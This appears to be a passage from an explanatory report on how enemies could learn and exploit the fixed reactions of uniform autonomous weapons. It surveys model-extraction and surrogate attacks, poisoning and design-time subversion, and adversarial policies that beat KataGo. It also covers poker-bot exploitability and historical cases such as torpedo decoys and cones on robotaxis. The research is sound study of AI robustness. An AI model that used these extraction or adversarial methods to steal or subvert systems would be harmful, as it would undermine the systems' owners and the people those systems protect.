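If such numbers exist, they give the opponent a goal that would explain all the responses. Usually many goals would, so the opponent can't tell which is the real one. A radar that switches between tasks is even harder to work out, because its responses serve several goals. *Deep multi-intentional inverse reinforcement learning for cognitive multi-function radar inverse cognition* (2024) proposes sorting the responses into groups while estimating a separate goal for each group.

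An enemy that provokes the weapons to learn their reactions loses decoys and sometimes lives, and can alert the owner to the testing. The owner may not notice, though. Vignard points out that operators who are used to surprising behaviour from AI have one less way to tell when something is wrong.

### Captured weapons and stolen files

An enemy that captures a working drone can run far more tests on it than it could on the battlefield. At one test a second, 45,000 tests take twelve and a half hours. The enemy can also examine the drone's camera and computer directly, and repeat a test under identical conditions, which removes much of the noise.

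How much of a weapon's software an enemy can read depends on how well the manufacturer protected it. Zhu and colleagues describe an industrial transport robot whose safety program an outsider could copy, alter and put back, partly because default passwords were still in place. The robot's manufacturer has since fixed the problem. Encryption would make copying harder, but an enemy with a working drone could still observe its reactions without reading its code.

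An enemy that steals the software has the decision logic itself, f and θ, and can test as many copies as it likes without capturing a weapon. Stolen training data is less direct but still useful, because an enemy who discovers that every training picture came from a forest has a good idea where to look for mistakes. A captured drone or a stolen file does not show which version the rest of the fleet is running today, what limits a commander has set for a particular mission, or what a human operator will do.

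The public knows little about how often such thefts succeed. The security researcher Olejnik cites a 2018 report by the US Government Accountability Office, which said that testers routinely found "mission-critical cyber vulnerabilities" in weapon systems. Olejnik also notes that militaries rarely disclose such findings. The test results are evidence that intruders could get into the systems, but not that anyone has copied a weapon's decision logic.

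An enemy with access to the developer could also plant a reaction of its own. *Subverting Skynet* (Maschmeyer, 2022) identifies three ways to subvert autonomous weapons: manipulating the algorithm during design, poisoning the training data so that the model learns something false, and manipulating the physical objects to which the weapon responds. An enemy who tampers with the design or the data can know the resulting flaw in advance, whereas one who works only with physical objects must first find out how the weapon reacts to them. Behavioural hacking, as Scharre uses the term, covers only the manipulation of objects.

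Maschmeyer argues that no technical fix is currently available and proposes two strategic remedies: counterintelligence to catch or pre-empt the saboteurs, and keeping human forces strong enough to defeat the weapons if they go rogue. Both would reduce the weapons' military value, and Maschmeyer concludes that for now the challenges of deploying them outweigh the opportunities. The second remedy looks especially expensive for a uniform fleet, since the human forces might have to defeat all of it at once.

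### Building a copy to practise on

Even without the software, an enemy can build a surrogate model that copies the weapon's behaviour from observations. The enemy records n situations and the weapon's action in each, (x₁, a₁) to (xₙ, aₙ), then adjusts the settings φ of the surrogate, g(x; φ), until it gives the recorded actions as often as possible. These settings needn't match the weapon's, because different settings can produce the same behaviour. Researchers call this imitation learning when the goal is to reproduce a skill, and model extraction when it is to copy someone else's model.

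In *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (2016), Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues trained models on Amazon's and BigML's online services, then tried to copy them using only the answers to queries. For four models, between 650 and 4,013 queries produced copies that agreed with the originals on every tested input. The fastest attack took 70 seconds and the slowest about 35 minutes.

These attacks were so efficient because the services also reported the model's confidence. In a simple model with d inputs, each confidence score gives one equation in d + 1 unknown settings, so d + 1 queries usually suffice. When Tramèr and colleagues used only the model's final answers, their copies still agreed with the originals on more than 99% of the input space for several kinds of model, but they needed up to 100 times as many queries. An enemy on the battlefield faces this harder case because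 it can see only whether a drone attacks, not the drone's confidence score.

More recent work gives a better idea of what it takes to copy an image classifier from its final answers alone. Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber (2025), in *Attackers Can Do Better*, copied networks that sort small photographs into ten categories. They measured fidelity, the share of test pictures on which the copy and the original gave the same answer, right or wrong. These are the results for one copy design against their most accurate target:

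| Pictures used to query the target | 1,000 queries | 5,000 queries | 45,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| The target's own training pictures | 82.7% | 88.9% | 95.4% |
| Similar photographs from another collection | 73.4% | 84.1% | 91.8% |
| Computer-generated pictures | 67.1% | 72.1% | 74.0% |

A copy trained on 1,000 suitable pictures matched the original model better than one trained on 45,000 computer-generated pictures. This partly helps an enemy, who owns the vehicles that the weapon is meant to find and can photograph them from any angle. But poor data can make an enemy overconfident. The copy trained on computer-generated pictures agreed with the original on 97.5% of the attacker's own validation pictures but on only 74% of the real test pictures.

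In the experiment, the targets' mistakes were the hardest thing to copy. The best copy of the most accurate target agreed with it on 96.8% of test pictures overall, but on only about half of the pictures that the target got wrong. For another target, the copy reproduced just 21% of the mistakes. A copy can therefore agree with its target on most pictures and still miss many of the errors an enemy would most like to exploit.

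*Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling* (2026) distinguishes copying a model's performance on ordinary inputs from copying its answers even on inputs designed to fool it. An enemy wants the second kind of copy. *Informationally Compressive Anonymization* (2026) notes that a copy may be quite accurate without reproducing the target's exact decision boundary. It also lists two conditions for extraction: the attacker must be able to query the model repeatedly, and the answers must be specific enough to train on. An enemy who captures a drone may meet both conditions, but one who only glimpses a drone a few times in combat probably meets neither.

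Copying a sequence of decisions is harder than copying single answers, because each action changes what happens next. In *Stealing Deep Reinforcement Learning Models for Fun and Profit*, Chen, Guo and colleagues (2020) copied models that play the video game Pong or balance a pole on a moving cart. They first trained a classifier to guess the target model's training method from its actions. On the pole task, the classifier was right 82% of the time on average, against 20% for random guessing among five methods. They then trained a copy against a second network that tried to distinguish the copy's behaviour from the target's.

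For one target on the pole task, the copy trained to imitate it had almost the same action probabilities in 97% of situations. A model trained with the same method, but without imitating the target, behaved quite differently. An enemy therefore can't count on reproducing a weapon's reactions just by training a similar model. When Chen and colleagues based the copy on the wrong training method, it rarely performed as well as the original.

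Both tasks are far simpler than combat, and the attackers could run the target and see its situation at every step. *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) says that extraction attacks on models of this kind remain limited compared with attacks on classifiers. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses*, report that researchers have reconstructed object-detection and route-planning models from self-driving systems without seeing inside them. But they say that current theory can't quantify how much of a model an attacker could extract under given constraints. So nobody can yet calculate how many sightings of a drone an enemy would need to learn its reactions.

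According to *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?* (2026), an attacker may defeat a defence that alters a language model's answers by rewriting those answers before training on them. A drone's owner has less room to use this kind of defence, because altering the drone's responses means altering what it does.

### From the copy to the real weapon

A surrogate is useful mainly because inputs that mislead one model often mislead another, an effect researchers call transfer. The enemy can inspect the surrogate closely, design inputs that fool it, and try only the most promising ones on the real weapon. If this raised the chance that a trick works from 2% to 20%, the enemy would need five tests on average instead of 50, and the search would cost $500,000 plus the price of the surrogate. Experiments with the board game Go have shown that even weak opponents can find winning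 tricks when they have unlimited practice against a frozen model.

Chen and colleagues used the game Pong to test whether inputs designed to mislead a stand-in model would also mislead the target models. They tried 1,000 inputs from each stand-in. The inputs succeeded more often when the stand-in and the target were trained with methods from the same family, although one family resisted them better than the rest.

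*When Robots Obey the Patch* (2025) extends the idea to models that control robots from camera images and written instructions. It describes how to use a surrogate model to design a single physical patch that also misleads other models. The method first makes the surrogate harder to fool, because earlier work on image classifiers found that inputs that fool a more robust surrogate are more likely to fool other models. This suggests that keeping a weapon's exact model secret may not be enough protection. However, fooling a robot's controller in an experiment is much easier than fooling a moving drone in bad weather.

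Researchers have slightly altered pictures so that neural networks took school buses for ostriches and turtles for rifles. Others used a cheap projector to change the light on a stop sign, and an AI system read it as a 30 mph speed limit. A person would not make these mistakes. In *The Weapon that Mistook a School Bus for an Ostrich*, Amoroso, Garcia and Tamburrini (2022) say that no patch can prevent them because they come from inherent weaknesses of deep learning. They argue that a human should remain involved as a "fail-safe" because an enemy could exploit the same weaknesses to cause friendly fire or attacks on civilians.

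They add that an enemy might probe a trained system to recover information about its training data, which would make the system easier to fool. They also warn that a weapon its user understands and can predict may suddenly become unpredictable under attack.

The argument is strong when a person can see the scene clearly but weaker when the person sees only what the machine reports. According to the article, an enemy could also feed false information to systems that merely advise human operators. In one experiment it describes, a manipulated picture led a program to identify a truck correctly but attribute its answer to the cloudy sky. A human is also less help against an ordinary decoy that looks like a tank to both people and machines. The examples show that misleading inputs exist, but they don't show that an enemy could find one for a weapon it has barely observed.

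### What the owner can hide

The owner can hide some of a weapon's reactions until wartime. Militaries do this with radars and radios, which may have wartime reserve modes. These are settings or procedures saved for a real conflict because they would lose their value if an enemy knew them in advance. An autonomous weapon could similarly use one model in exercises and another in war. The enemy would then learn little about the wartime model from years of peacetime observation.

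A reserve mode is hard to keep secret for long once the fighting starts. If the whole fleet switches at once, the enemy can start learning the new reactions from every drone on the same day. The owner must also test the mode where the enemy can't watch, and keep it off any drone that might be captured before the switch. Ordinary software changes also make the enemy's knowledge out of date, but a retrained model may keep many of its old weaknesses, particularly if most of its training data stays the same.

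An owner can also deliberately mislead the enemy. *Deceptive Sequential Decision-Making via Regularized Policy Optimization* (2025) distinguishes three kinds of deception. The first leads an observer to any wrong conclusion about a system's goal, the second leads to one particular wrong conclusion, and the third makes two goals falsely appear equally plausible.

Pattanayak and colleagues simulated a radar that responds slightly worse than it could, so that its true goal barely fits the opponent's data. In simulations with 50 manoeuvres, small losses of performance confused the opponent considerably. The deviations required to hide one goal were about a tenth as large as those required for another. The radar would hide its goal best by responding to everything in the same way, but it would then perform poorly.

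Their opponent doesn't know that the radar is hiding anything, and a suspicious one might be harder to fool. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (2025) describes the same trade-off, in which the radar gives up a little performance to make jamming harder. A uniform fleet has to give up more, because every copy that the enemy can observe must disguise its reactions. A few drones still running the old software could reveal the real ones.

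## What happens in experiments when an opponent trains against a fixed AI?

An opponent that can practise against a frozen copy of an AI usually finds a way to beat it, even when the AI normally plays far better than any human. The best evidence comes from Go, a board game in which two players place stones on a grid, capture stones by surrounding them, and win by controlling more of the board. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues attacked KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program.

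### Practising against a frozen KataGo

KataGo learned Go by playing against itself. Its neural network proposes moves and estimates the chance of winning, and the program can also search ahead before it moves. Search is usually measured in "visits", roughly the number of future positions the program examines. Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo plays at the level of a weak professional without search and better than any human with more than about 128 visits per move.

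The attacker was a much smaller network that started from random weights. It played against fixed copies of KataGo, beginning with early, weak versions and moving on to stronger ones as it improved. It learned only from its own moves, because the aim was to beat KataGo, not to imitate it. When the attacker searched ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies, so the team needed to be able to run KataGo on any position, but the attack did not use KataGo's weights.

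The first attacker won 99.9% of its games when KataGo played without search. Its training took the equivalent of about 20 days on one Nvidia V100 processor, or 0.13% of the computing used to train KataGo. The attacker won because KataGo passed its turn too early. The attacker then passed as well, which ended the game with the attacker ahead under the scoring rules in use. This method stopped working once KataGo searched 32 visits per move.

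The team then added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing while passing could still change the result. The first attacker lost all 1,000 test games against the repaired program. But a new attacker, trained against the repaired version, found a different weakness that the original KataGo also had. This attacker gets KataGo to build a ring of stones around a small group, then surrounds the ring and captures it. KataGo's estimated chance of winning usually stays above 99% for most of the game, and often collapses only one move before the capture.

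The repair also created a new weakness. Passing is sometimes the best choice in Go, and another attacker learned to set up positions where the repaired KataGo had to make a damaging move instead of passing. That attacker lost to the unrepaired version.

More search made the ring attack less effective but did not stop it. These are the results against the original KataGo:

| KataGo's visits per move | Ring attacker's win rate | Games played |
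|---|---|---|
| No search | 100% | 1,000 |
| 4,096 | 97.3% | 1,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 82% | 50 |
| 10,000,000 | 72% | 50 |

Ten million visits take more than an hour per move on a high-end home computer. The team also picked five positions from games that KataGo had lost and gave it a billion visits to find a winning move, but it chose a losing move in all five.

The ring attacker needed about a million games and 2,223 GPU-days of training, which the team estimated was 14% of KataGo's training. An earlier version with a little over half that training won 94% of games against the repaired KataGo at 4,096 visits.

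The attacker is bad at Go. It lost to a novice on the research team and ranked at about a beginner's level after more than 2,300 games on a public server. This is good evidence that it had found a specific weakness in KataGo and had not simply become a stronger player. KataGo is not the only program with such weaknesses. *Approximate exploitability*, a separate paper, reports an attacker that won 65% of its games against a replica of AlphaZero, another self-taught program, at 800 visits.

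### People learn the trick

The ring attacker did much worse against programs it had never trained against. It won 8 of 132 games (6.1%) against Leela Zero and 5 of 142 (3.5%) against ELF OpenGo. These wins are still notable because the best human players almost never beat these programs, and the attacker was handicapped by using KataGo's network to predict its opponents' moves.

A Go expert on Wang and colleagues' team did far better after studying the attacker's games and learning to play the ring attack without a computer's help. The expert won 14 of 15 games against the strongest bot on the KGS Go server, a version of KataGo that somebody else had set up. The expert also won after giving the bot nine free stones at the start, which would make a human professional practically certain to beat anyone. Leela Zero, running at 100,000 visits per move, lost to the expert too. Other people have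 since used ring attacks to beat ELF OpenGo, FineArt and Sai.

Go players had used KataGo as a training partner since 2019, but as far as the team knows, nobody had exploited the weakness before a computer found the attack. A person could then understand the attack and carry it out.

### Attempts to repair the weakness

KataGo's developer responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of its practice games from ring positions. By May 2023, the old attacker won none of 50 games against the retrained KataGo at 32 visits. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker for another 1,155 GPU-days, and it won 47% of games against KataGo at 4,096 visits, still using ring positions.

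Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested this defence at later stages, along with two others. For one, they put KataGo through nine rounds in which an attacker looked for a weakness and KataGo then trained against it. For the other, they replaced KataGo's type of network, which builds up its view of the board from small neighbourhoods, with a vision transformer, which can connect distant parts of the board directly. They trained new attackers against each defended program:

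| Program | Visits per move | Attacker's win rate | Attacker's training as a share of the program's |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo with no defence | 4,096 | 97% | 10% |
| Practice on ring positions, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% | 13% |
| Practice on ring positions, May 2024 | 4,096 | 75% | 9% |
| Practice on ring positions, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 4,096 | 59% | 26% |
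| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% | 467% |

The 10% for the undefended program is lower than the earlier 14% because Tseng and colleagues use a higher estimate of the compute used to train KataGo. The 467% is weak evidence that the transformer resists attack, because that program had only 563 GPU-days of training and almost any attacker would have used more.

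All the attackers in the table won with some form of ring. Another attacker, not in the table, used a new trick to make the December 2023 program give away two stones for nothing. It won 91% of games at 512 visits but did worse when KataGo searched more. The defences did make attacks harder. One new attacker beat the nine-round program in 81% of games at 512 visits but in only 4% at 4,096 visits.

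Since the transformer had the same weakness, the type of network probably isn't the cause. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play, in which a program trains against copies of itself. Such a program may never encounter the positions it misplays. Weapons trained against copies of themselves in a simulator could have the same problem.

Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, had more success with a network that mixes the two types. In 720 games that started from positions already containing a ring, the mixed network lost to the original ring attacker 23.9% of the time, compared with 70.4% for a conventional network. However, they didn't train a new attacker against the mixed network. KataGo's first repair had also done well against the old attacker, so the result is weak evidence of how the network would fare against an opponent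 that adapts.

The same pattern appears outside Go. *Probing and Enhancing the Robustness of GNN-based QEC Decoders with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes an attack on software that corrects errors in quantum computers. Retraining the software cut the attacker's success rate from 91.2% to 16.2%, but a newly trained attacker then found another weak point.

Tseng and colleagues found that protecting a program against an attack that doesn't change takes little computing. Over their nine rounds, finding the attacks took 18 times as much computing as training KataGo to resist them. They think that training against a large enough collection of attacks might eventually work. A weapon's owner could benefit from the same imbalance, but only after seeing the attack, and by then the enemy may have used it on many weapons.

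### OpenAI Five's public matches

OpenAI Five, a team of AI players for the video game Dota 2, held up much better, though in a weaker test. In Dota 2, two teams of five fight to destroy each other's base. OpenAI already knew that people could exploit its earlier one-on-one bot. OpenAI's *More on Dota 2* (2017) reports that visitors to a tournament played more than 1,000 games against that bot, and that their successful tricks fell into three types. In one, a player repeatedly lured the computer-controlled soldiers that march with each side into a chase around the map, until the bot's tower fell. A professional had also beaten the bot after buying an unusual item early. The bot was generally very good at judging who would win a fight, but it had never practised against anyone who had that item so soon.

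In April 2019 OpenAI let the public play against OpenAI Five for four days to find out whether people could exploit it consistently. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) reports that 3,193 teams played 7,257 games and that OpenAI Five won 99.4% of them, counting games that the humans abandoned. Only 29 teams beat it, winning a total of 42 games.

ONE Esports' *OpenAI's bots trounced humans 7215 to 42 in Dota 2* describes a team that beat OpenAI Five ten games in a row by split-pushing, in which players spread out to attack several parts of the map instead of meeting the enemy in one big fight. OpenAI Five relied heavily on big group fights, which may be why split-pushing worked. The other 28 winning teams had at most 32 wins between them, so nearly all won just once. At least one team had clearly found a repeatable way to win, but most of OpenAI Five's losses could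 have been due to bad luck or unusually good play by its opponents.

OpenAI Five's 99.4% win rate came against people who played about two games each. None of them spent months training a program against a frozen copy of it. KataGo would have looked just as safe in 2021, after two years of public use.

### Poker programs and their worst-case opponents

In poker, researchers can measure how much a fixed strategy can lose. Lisý and Bowling (2016), in *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots*, tested programs that play two-player no-limit Texas hold'em, which has almost no limits on bet size. Their attack needs access to the program's full strategy, including the probability of each action with each possible hand. It starts by treating every hidden hand as equally likely, updates those probabilities after each bet, and picks the action with the best average result, assuming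 nobody bets again.

This is a crude way to play, so the best possible opponent against the program would win at least as much. Yet each of the four competition programs in the main test lost more than 3.18 big blinds per hand. A big blind is the larger of the two forced bets that open a hand, and a player who folded every hand would lose only 0.75 big blinds per hand. In the 2016 competition, fewer than 0.024 big blinds per hand separated the top three programs when they played one another, and the least exploitable of the four tested programs had lost to one of the other three. The competition measured how well the programs played against each other, which did not reveal that all of them had such large weaknesses.

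These programs already chose their actions at random with set probabilities, but the probabilities were wrong. The full game has more than 10^160 decision points, far too many to solve, so the designers solved a smaller version that treated similar hands as identical and allowed only a few bet sizes. Wang and colleagues suggest that the underlying method, counterfactual regret minimization, might produce Go programs that are harder to exploit. The poker results suggest that the method works less well when designers must simplify the game first, as weapon designers certainly would.

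A fifth program distinguished every hand but still considered only a few bet sizes. When Lisý and Bowling limited their attack to those same bets, the attack lost 0.54 big blinds per hand, although an exact calculation showed that a perfect opponent would have won 0.09. When they allowed 56 bet sizes, the attack won 2.4. A tester who stopped after the first result would have wrongly concluded that the program was safe. Its big weakness was in the bets its designers had left out, and an enemy in war can likewise take actions that a weapon's designers left out of their simulator.

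### Simulated air combat

There seems to be no public experiment that trains an attacker against a frozen combat AI, as the Go researchers did with a Go AI. The closest physical example may be a 2020 experiment by Gleave and others, which Tseng and colleagues describe as a contest between simulated humanoids. The attackers could often win by causing small changes in their opponents' movements. Those opponents performed below human level, so the team went on to attack KataGo.

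Recent work on air combat has concentrated on training better AI pilots. *BVR Sim* (Sun and Tan, 2026) presents a simulator for fights between aircraft too far apart to see each other. It runs 104 simulated seconds per real second in one-on-one fights, so one copy can run about 30,000 five-minute fights a day. It includes scripted opponents, the simplest form of fixed decision logic. An AI that learns to beat a script might have become a good pilot or might have found a flaw in the script, and its win rate alone wouldn't show which. The Go researchers' check would help here. If the AI beats the script but loses to pilots whom the script can beat, it has probably found a flaw.

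*Evolutionary Enhanced Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Cooperative Air Combat* (2026) trains AI pilots against a growing pool of opponents that starts with a rule-based expert program. This variety might make the pilots harder to exploit than self-play alone would, but measuring the difference would require training an attacker against the finished pilots.

*Integrating Simulation and Machine Learning for Autonomous Aerial Combat Agents* (2026), which summarises a doctoral thesis, reports that AI pilots developed cooperative tactics that fighter pilots recognised from their own training. It leaves self-play against adaptive opponents for future work. Recognisably good tactics are encouraging but may still be exploitable, as KataGo's play also looked excellent and it still lost to opponents trained against it.

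### What carries over to weapons

An enemy could not repeat the Go experiment on a battlefield. At four flights a day, a million trials would take almost 700 years, and even the 92,000 games used to find the passing trick would take 63 years. The enemy would need a simulator, plus a captured weapon, stolen software or a surrogate model to run in it. The search itself might then be cheap. If a GPU-day costs $50, training the ring attacker would cost about $111,000, compared with $5 million for the trial-and-error search in the earlier example. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes a method called MADRID that needs no trained attacker and searches directly for situations in which a fixed AI performs badly.

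Go can be simulated exactly, but combat simulators leave out or distort a great deal. An attacker trained on a poor copy of a weapon may fail against the real one, much as the ring attacker's win rate fell from 97% against KataGo to 6% or less against other programs. The Go attacker also saw the whole board and had around 200 moves to set its trap, whereas an enemy facing a drone sees much less and may have only a minute or two.

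Other differences make weapons look more vulnerable than KataGo. A small drone that must react within a fraction of a second has little time or computing power to search ahead, and KataGo did worst when it played without search. Tseng and colleagues argue that Go should be one of the easier domains for building a robust AI, because the programs are so strong and an opponent has so few legal moves. A drone's designers have to prepare for smoke, paint, decoys and anything else an enemy might try.

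The human victories are probably the most relevant result for a uniform fleet. Soldiers would need only a clear description of a trick, not the computer that found it, and they could adjust the trick when the real weapon behaved a little differently from the simulated one. It is harder to judge how much training they would need, since the person who first copied the ring attack was already an expert at Go.

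## Has anyone exploited the fixed reactions of automated systems in use?

People have exploited the fixed reactions of automated systems several times. The best-documented cases come from a stock exchange, the streets of San Francisco and the Battle of the Atlantic, and there is much less evidence about modern AI-guided weapons.

Many countermeasures against weapons don't depend on predictable decisions. Scharre (2024) said in *Four Battlegrounds for Artificial Intelligence* that most drones in Ukraine were remotely piloted and useless without their radio link, so both sides jammed it. Jamming attacks communications, so it would work just as well if every drone ran different software. A smokescreen attacks sensing by keeping information from the weapon. Behavioural hacking, by contrast, requires a system that receives information and reacts to it in a way the enemy foresaw.

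### A trading robot in Oslo

In the winter of 2007–08 two Norwegian day traders made money by predicting how a trading robot would change its prices. The robot belonged to Timber Hill, an automated trading firm, and offered to buy and sell the same shares all day. Its selling price was slightly higher than its buying price, and the firm earned the difference.

The Norwegian Supreme Court judgment that settled the case, *HR-2012-00919-A* (2012), describes how the robot moved both of its prices after every trade in some rarely traded shares, however few shares changed hands. The traders didn't know each other, and each found this weakness independently, just by watching orders and trades on the exchange.

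An example with invented prices shows why the rule was costly. Suppose the robot sells at 100 kroner, buys at 98, and raises both prices by 1 krone each time someone buys from it. A trader buys 1,000 shares at 100, then makes five purchases of 10 shares each, at 101, 102, 103, 104 and 105. The robot's buying price is then 104. If it buys all 1,050 shares at that price, the trader has paid 105,150 kroner and received 109,200, a profit of 4,050. Without the five small purchases, the robot would have paid only 99 per share and the trader would have lost 1,000 kroner.

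The real robot lowered its prices again as the traders sold, so the last shares sold for less than the first. The traders also did the reverse, selling first and buying back at a lower price. Prosecutors charged one trader with 42 episodes, which grossed 243,000 kroner, and the other with 30, which grossed 156,442 kroner. The gains averaged less than 6,000 kroner per episode, and the traders sometimes lost money. They had to finish each sequence quickly, often within a few minutes, before another buyer or seller disturbed the pattern.

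The exchange's surveillance system raised automatic alarms, and on 14 March 2008 the exchange halted trading in one of the shares. Timber Hill stopped changing its prices after every trade. A district court gave both traders suspended prison sentences in 2010, but an appeal court acquitted them a year later and the Supreme Court upheld the acquittal by three votes to two.

The robot had correct information about each trade, so the weakness lay entirely in its decision logic. Judge Webster, for the majority, noted that a firm may sensibly choose a program that loses something to clever opponents if a better one would cost more. Judge Tønder, dissenting, replied that a human trader would soon have noticed the losses and stopped, whereas the robot repeated its mistake until the people responsible for it found out, which took months. Both arguments apply to a uniform fleet, but a military that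 tolerates a known weakness risks more than the few hundred thousand kroner at stake in this case.

### Spoofing and the flash crash

A spoofer places orders to buy or sell that they intend to cancel before anyone accepts them. Trading programs that treat waiting orders as evidence of demand adjust their prices, and the spoofer then trades at the new price. The spoofer doesn't need to know how any one firm's program works, because many programs react in much the same way. The US Congress banned spoofing by name in 2010.

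The most famous case linked to spoofing is the flash crash of 6 May 2010, when US share prices fell steeply and mostly recovered within about half an hour. In 2015 US prosecutors charged Navinder Sarao, who traded from home in London, with contributing to the crash. He pleaded guilty to spoofing the following year, but people still dispute how much his orders contributed to the crash.

The US market regulators' joint report of 2010 had instead emphasised one large investor's program for selling 75,000 futures contracts. The program aimed to make up 9% of recent trading volume, regardless of price. When fast-trading firms began passing contracts back and forth among themselves, volume rose, so the program sold faster even though few new buyers had arrived. If that account is right, a fixed reaction did a great deal of damage without anyone setting out to exploit it. The crash is therefore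 weak evidence about what a deliberate opponent can do.

### Traffic cones on robotaxis

In the summer of 2023 an anonymous group called Safe Street Rebel disabled driverless taxis in San Francisco by putting traffic cones on their hoods. KQED's *SF Activists Protest, Immobilize Driverless Cars With Traffic Cones* describes a car whose side lights began to flash and which then stayed still. The group had been cataloguing the cars' mistakes for months and needed no access to their software. In a video quoted by Fortune (2023), it told viewers to find a cone, make sure the car was empty and place the cone gently on the hood.

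The protesters got the attention they wanted, but they failed to stop California's regulator from voting 3–1 to let both robotaxi companies, Waymo and Cruise, carry passengers at all hours. The companies' immediate response was to send people to the disabled cars. KSL TV's *San Francisco activists use orange cones to thwart robotaxis* reported that a disabled car stayed stuck until a technician reset it, and according to Mission Local, a company team could arrive within ten minutes.

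Neither company told reporters why a cone stopped its cars. The weakness may have been in sensing, if the cone blocked a sensor, or in decision logic, if it triggered a rule to stop when something unexpected was in the way. Ziwen Wan, a computer scientist at the University of California, Irvine, favoured the second kind of explanation. He had found that ordinary roadside objects could make self-driving software behave dangerously, partly because its designers make it extremely cautious. His research used open-source data, though, not either company's software.

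The trick worked on both companies' cars. If it worked because the cars were cautious, two separate manufacturers had built in the same exploitable reaction by pursuing the same reasonable goal.

But the protesters could stop only one car at a time. On the night Mission Local followed them, they took 45 minutes to stop two. If each car was back in service after ten minutes, one team working at that pace would have a car stopped less than half the time. Waymo was running about 100 cars at a time and Cruise up to 300 at night, so keeping all 400 stopped at once would have taken about 900 teams.

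### Noisemakers against homing torpedoes

The German navy's acoustic torpedoes are the closest historical match to a fleet of identical autonomous weapons. A U-boat fired one towards a ship, and the torpedo steered towards any loud noise that came within range, normally the ship's propellers. The Allies responded by towing noisemakers that were louder than the propellers. These were metal bars or pipes that knocked together in the water about 200 yards behind the ship.

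*Countermeasures to the German Acoustic Torpedo*, a US Navy operations-research report, describes how the Allies worked out the torpedo's reactions. By May 1943, four months before the first attacks, British intelligence had estimated its speed and turning circle, but nobody knew how well its hydrophones (underwater microphones) picked up sound from behind. This mattered if the torpedo overran a noise-making decoy, leaving the decoy behind it and the ship ahead. The torpedo would turn back towards the louder decoy if its hydrophones worked equally well in all directions, but it might continue and hit the ship if they were insensitive to the rear.

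The British planned for the second possibility and designed a pair of decoys to tow side by side, so that a torpedo leaving one would still pick up the other. The Americans settled on a single decoy, which was easier to handle. Prisoners had told them, wrongly, that the hydrophones were along the torpedo's sides, which seemed to support that choice.

American analysts then built on paper what would now be called a surrogate model. They drew templates of the torpedo's possible turns and hydrophone patterns and used them to trace where it would go under each set of assumptions. After a prisoner described the nose of an early version, the T-4, the Allies also reconstructed its hydrophones and measured their sensitivity in every direction.

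The surrogate was wrong in some important respects. On 4 June 1944 American ships captured the submarine U-505 with two of the newer T-5 torpedoes on board. The T-5s were most sensitive to sound at about 27.5 kilohertz, compared with about 5 kilohertz for the reconstructed T-4, and they were much less sensitive to sound from behind than the analysts had hoped. The analysts now calculated that a T-5 might sometimes get past a single decoy.

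When the Navy ran the captured torpedoes against its decoys in October 1944, the decoys worked well. The torpedoes swerved so widely on approach that they never passed directly over a decoy. Engineers explained this only after the war. Because of the decoy's loud, clattering noise, the steering circuit needed a much bigger difference between left and right before it would reverse the rudder, so the torpedo turned too far each time. The Allies were exploiting a reaction they did not understand, and they discovered it by testing real torpedoes.

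Even then, the British suspected that a second version of the T-5, which had a flat nose and a different amplifier, might not swerve in the same way. As a precaution, they towed their single decoy twice as far behind the ship as the Americans did.

It is hard to judge how many ships the decoys saved, because crews usually noticed only the torpedoes that hit. The Navy report counts 51 probable T-5 hits, 32 of them on antisubmarine ships. Seven of those 32 ships were towing decoys and 22 probably had no countermeasure, but the comparison means little without the number of ships that towed decoys and were not hit. Gregory's *Surface Ships defences* gives a different count, based on German records, of 77 hits from 464 torpedoes fired, or about 17%. Some of the misses were probably duds. However, witnesses did see a few decoys work. Legion Magazine's *GNATs versus CATs* quotes a telegraphist who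 watched a torpedo blow up against the decoy behind a Canadian frigate in April 1944, leaving the ship undamaged.

The defenders adapted faster than Germany did. Canada began work on its decoy on 21 September 1943, while the first attacks were still under way, and was distributing 400 sets within days. Germany later developed an improved torpedo, the T11, which was less susceptible to decoys according to NavWeaps, but the war ended before it could make a difference. In the meantime, the German navy reportedly ordered U-boats not to fire T-5s near a noisemaker unless the U-boat was almost directly behind the target. If commanders obeyed, the decoys protected some ships by keeping U-boats from firing.

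The torpedoes' main weakness was their decision logic. The hydrophones detected both the ship and the decoy, but the steering rule sent the torpedo towards the decoy. The poor sensitivity to the rear was a sensing limitation, and it helped the torpedo. The decoys also had drawbacks for the Allies, since they interfered with the ship's own sonar and gave submarines early warning of the ship's approach.

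### Trained models and unfamiliar sights

Scharre's book *Four Battlegrounds* (2023) describes a test in which eight US Marines defeated a robot that was supposed to detect people. DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, was developing the robot. The Marines spent six days walking around in front of it to provide training data. On the seventh day, they tried to get close enough to touch it without being detected.

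Task & Purpose's *Marines outwitted an AI security camera by hiding in a cardboard box* reports that the camera did not detect any of the Marines who approached it. Two somersaulted for 300 metres, two hid under a cardboard box, and one walked behind a stripped fir tree. The box and the tree were in full view, so the weakness was mainly that the trained model had learned what a walking person looks like and little else.

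The Marines knew what the training data contained because they had just supplied it, an advantage few enemies have. Several quite different tricks all worked, which also suggests that the model had very large gaps and that fooling it didn't require a clever exploit. More varied training would have been the obvious fix, and Scharre told Task & Purpose that the result did not represent what AI could do by 2023. The Marines were testing one experimental system, not fighting a fleet.

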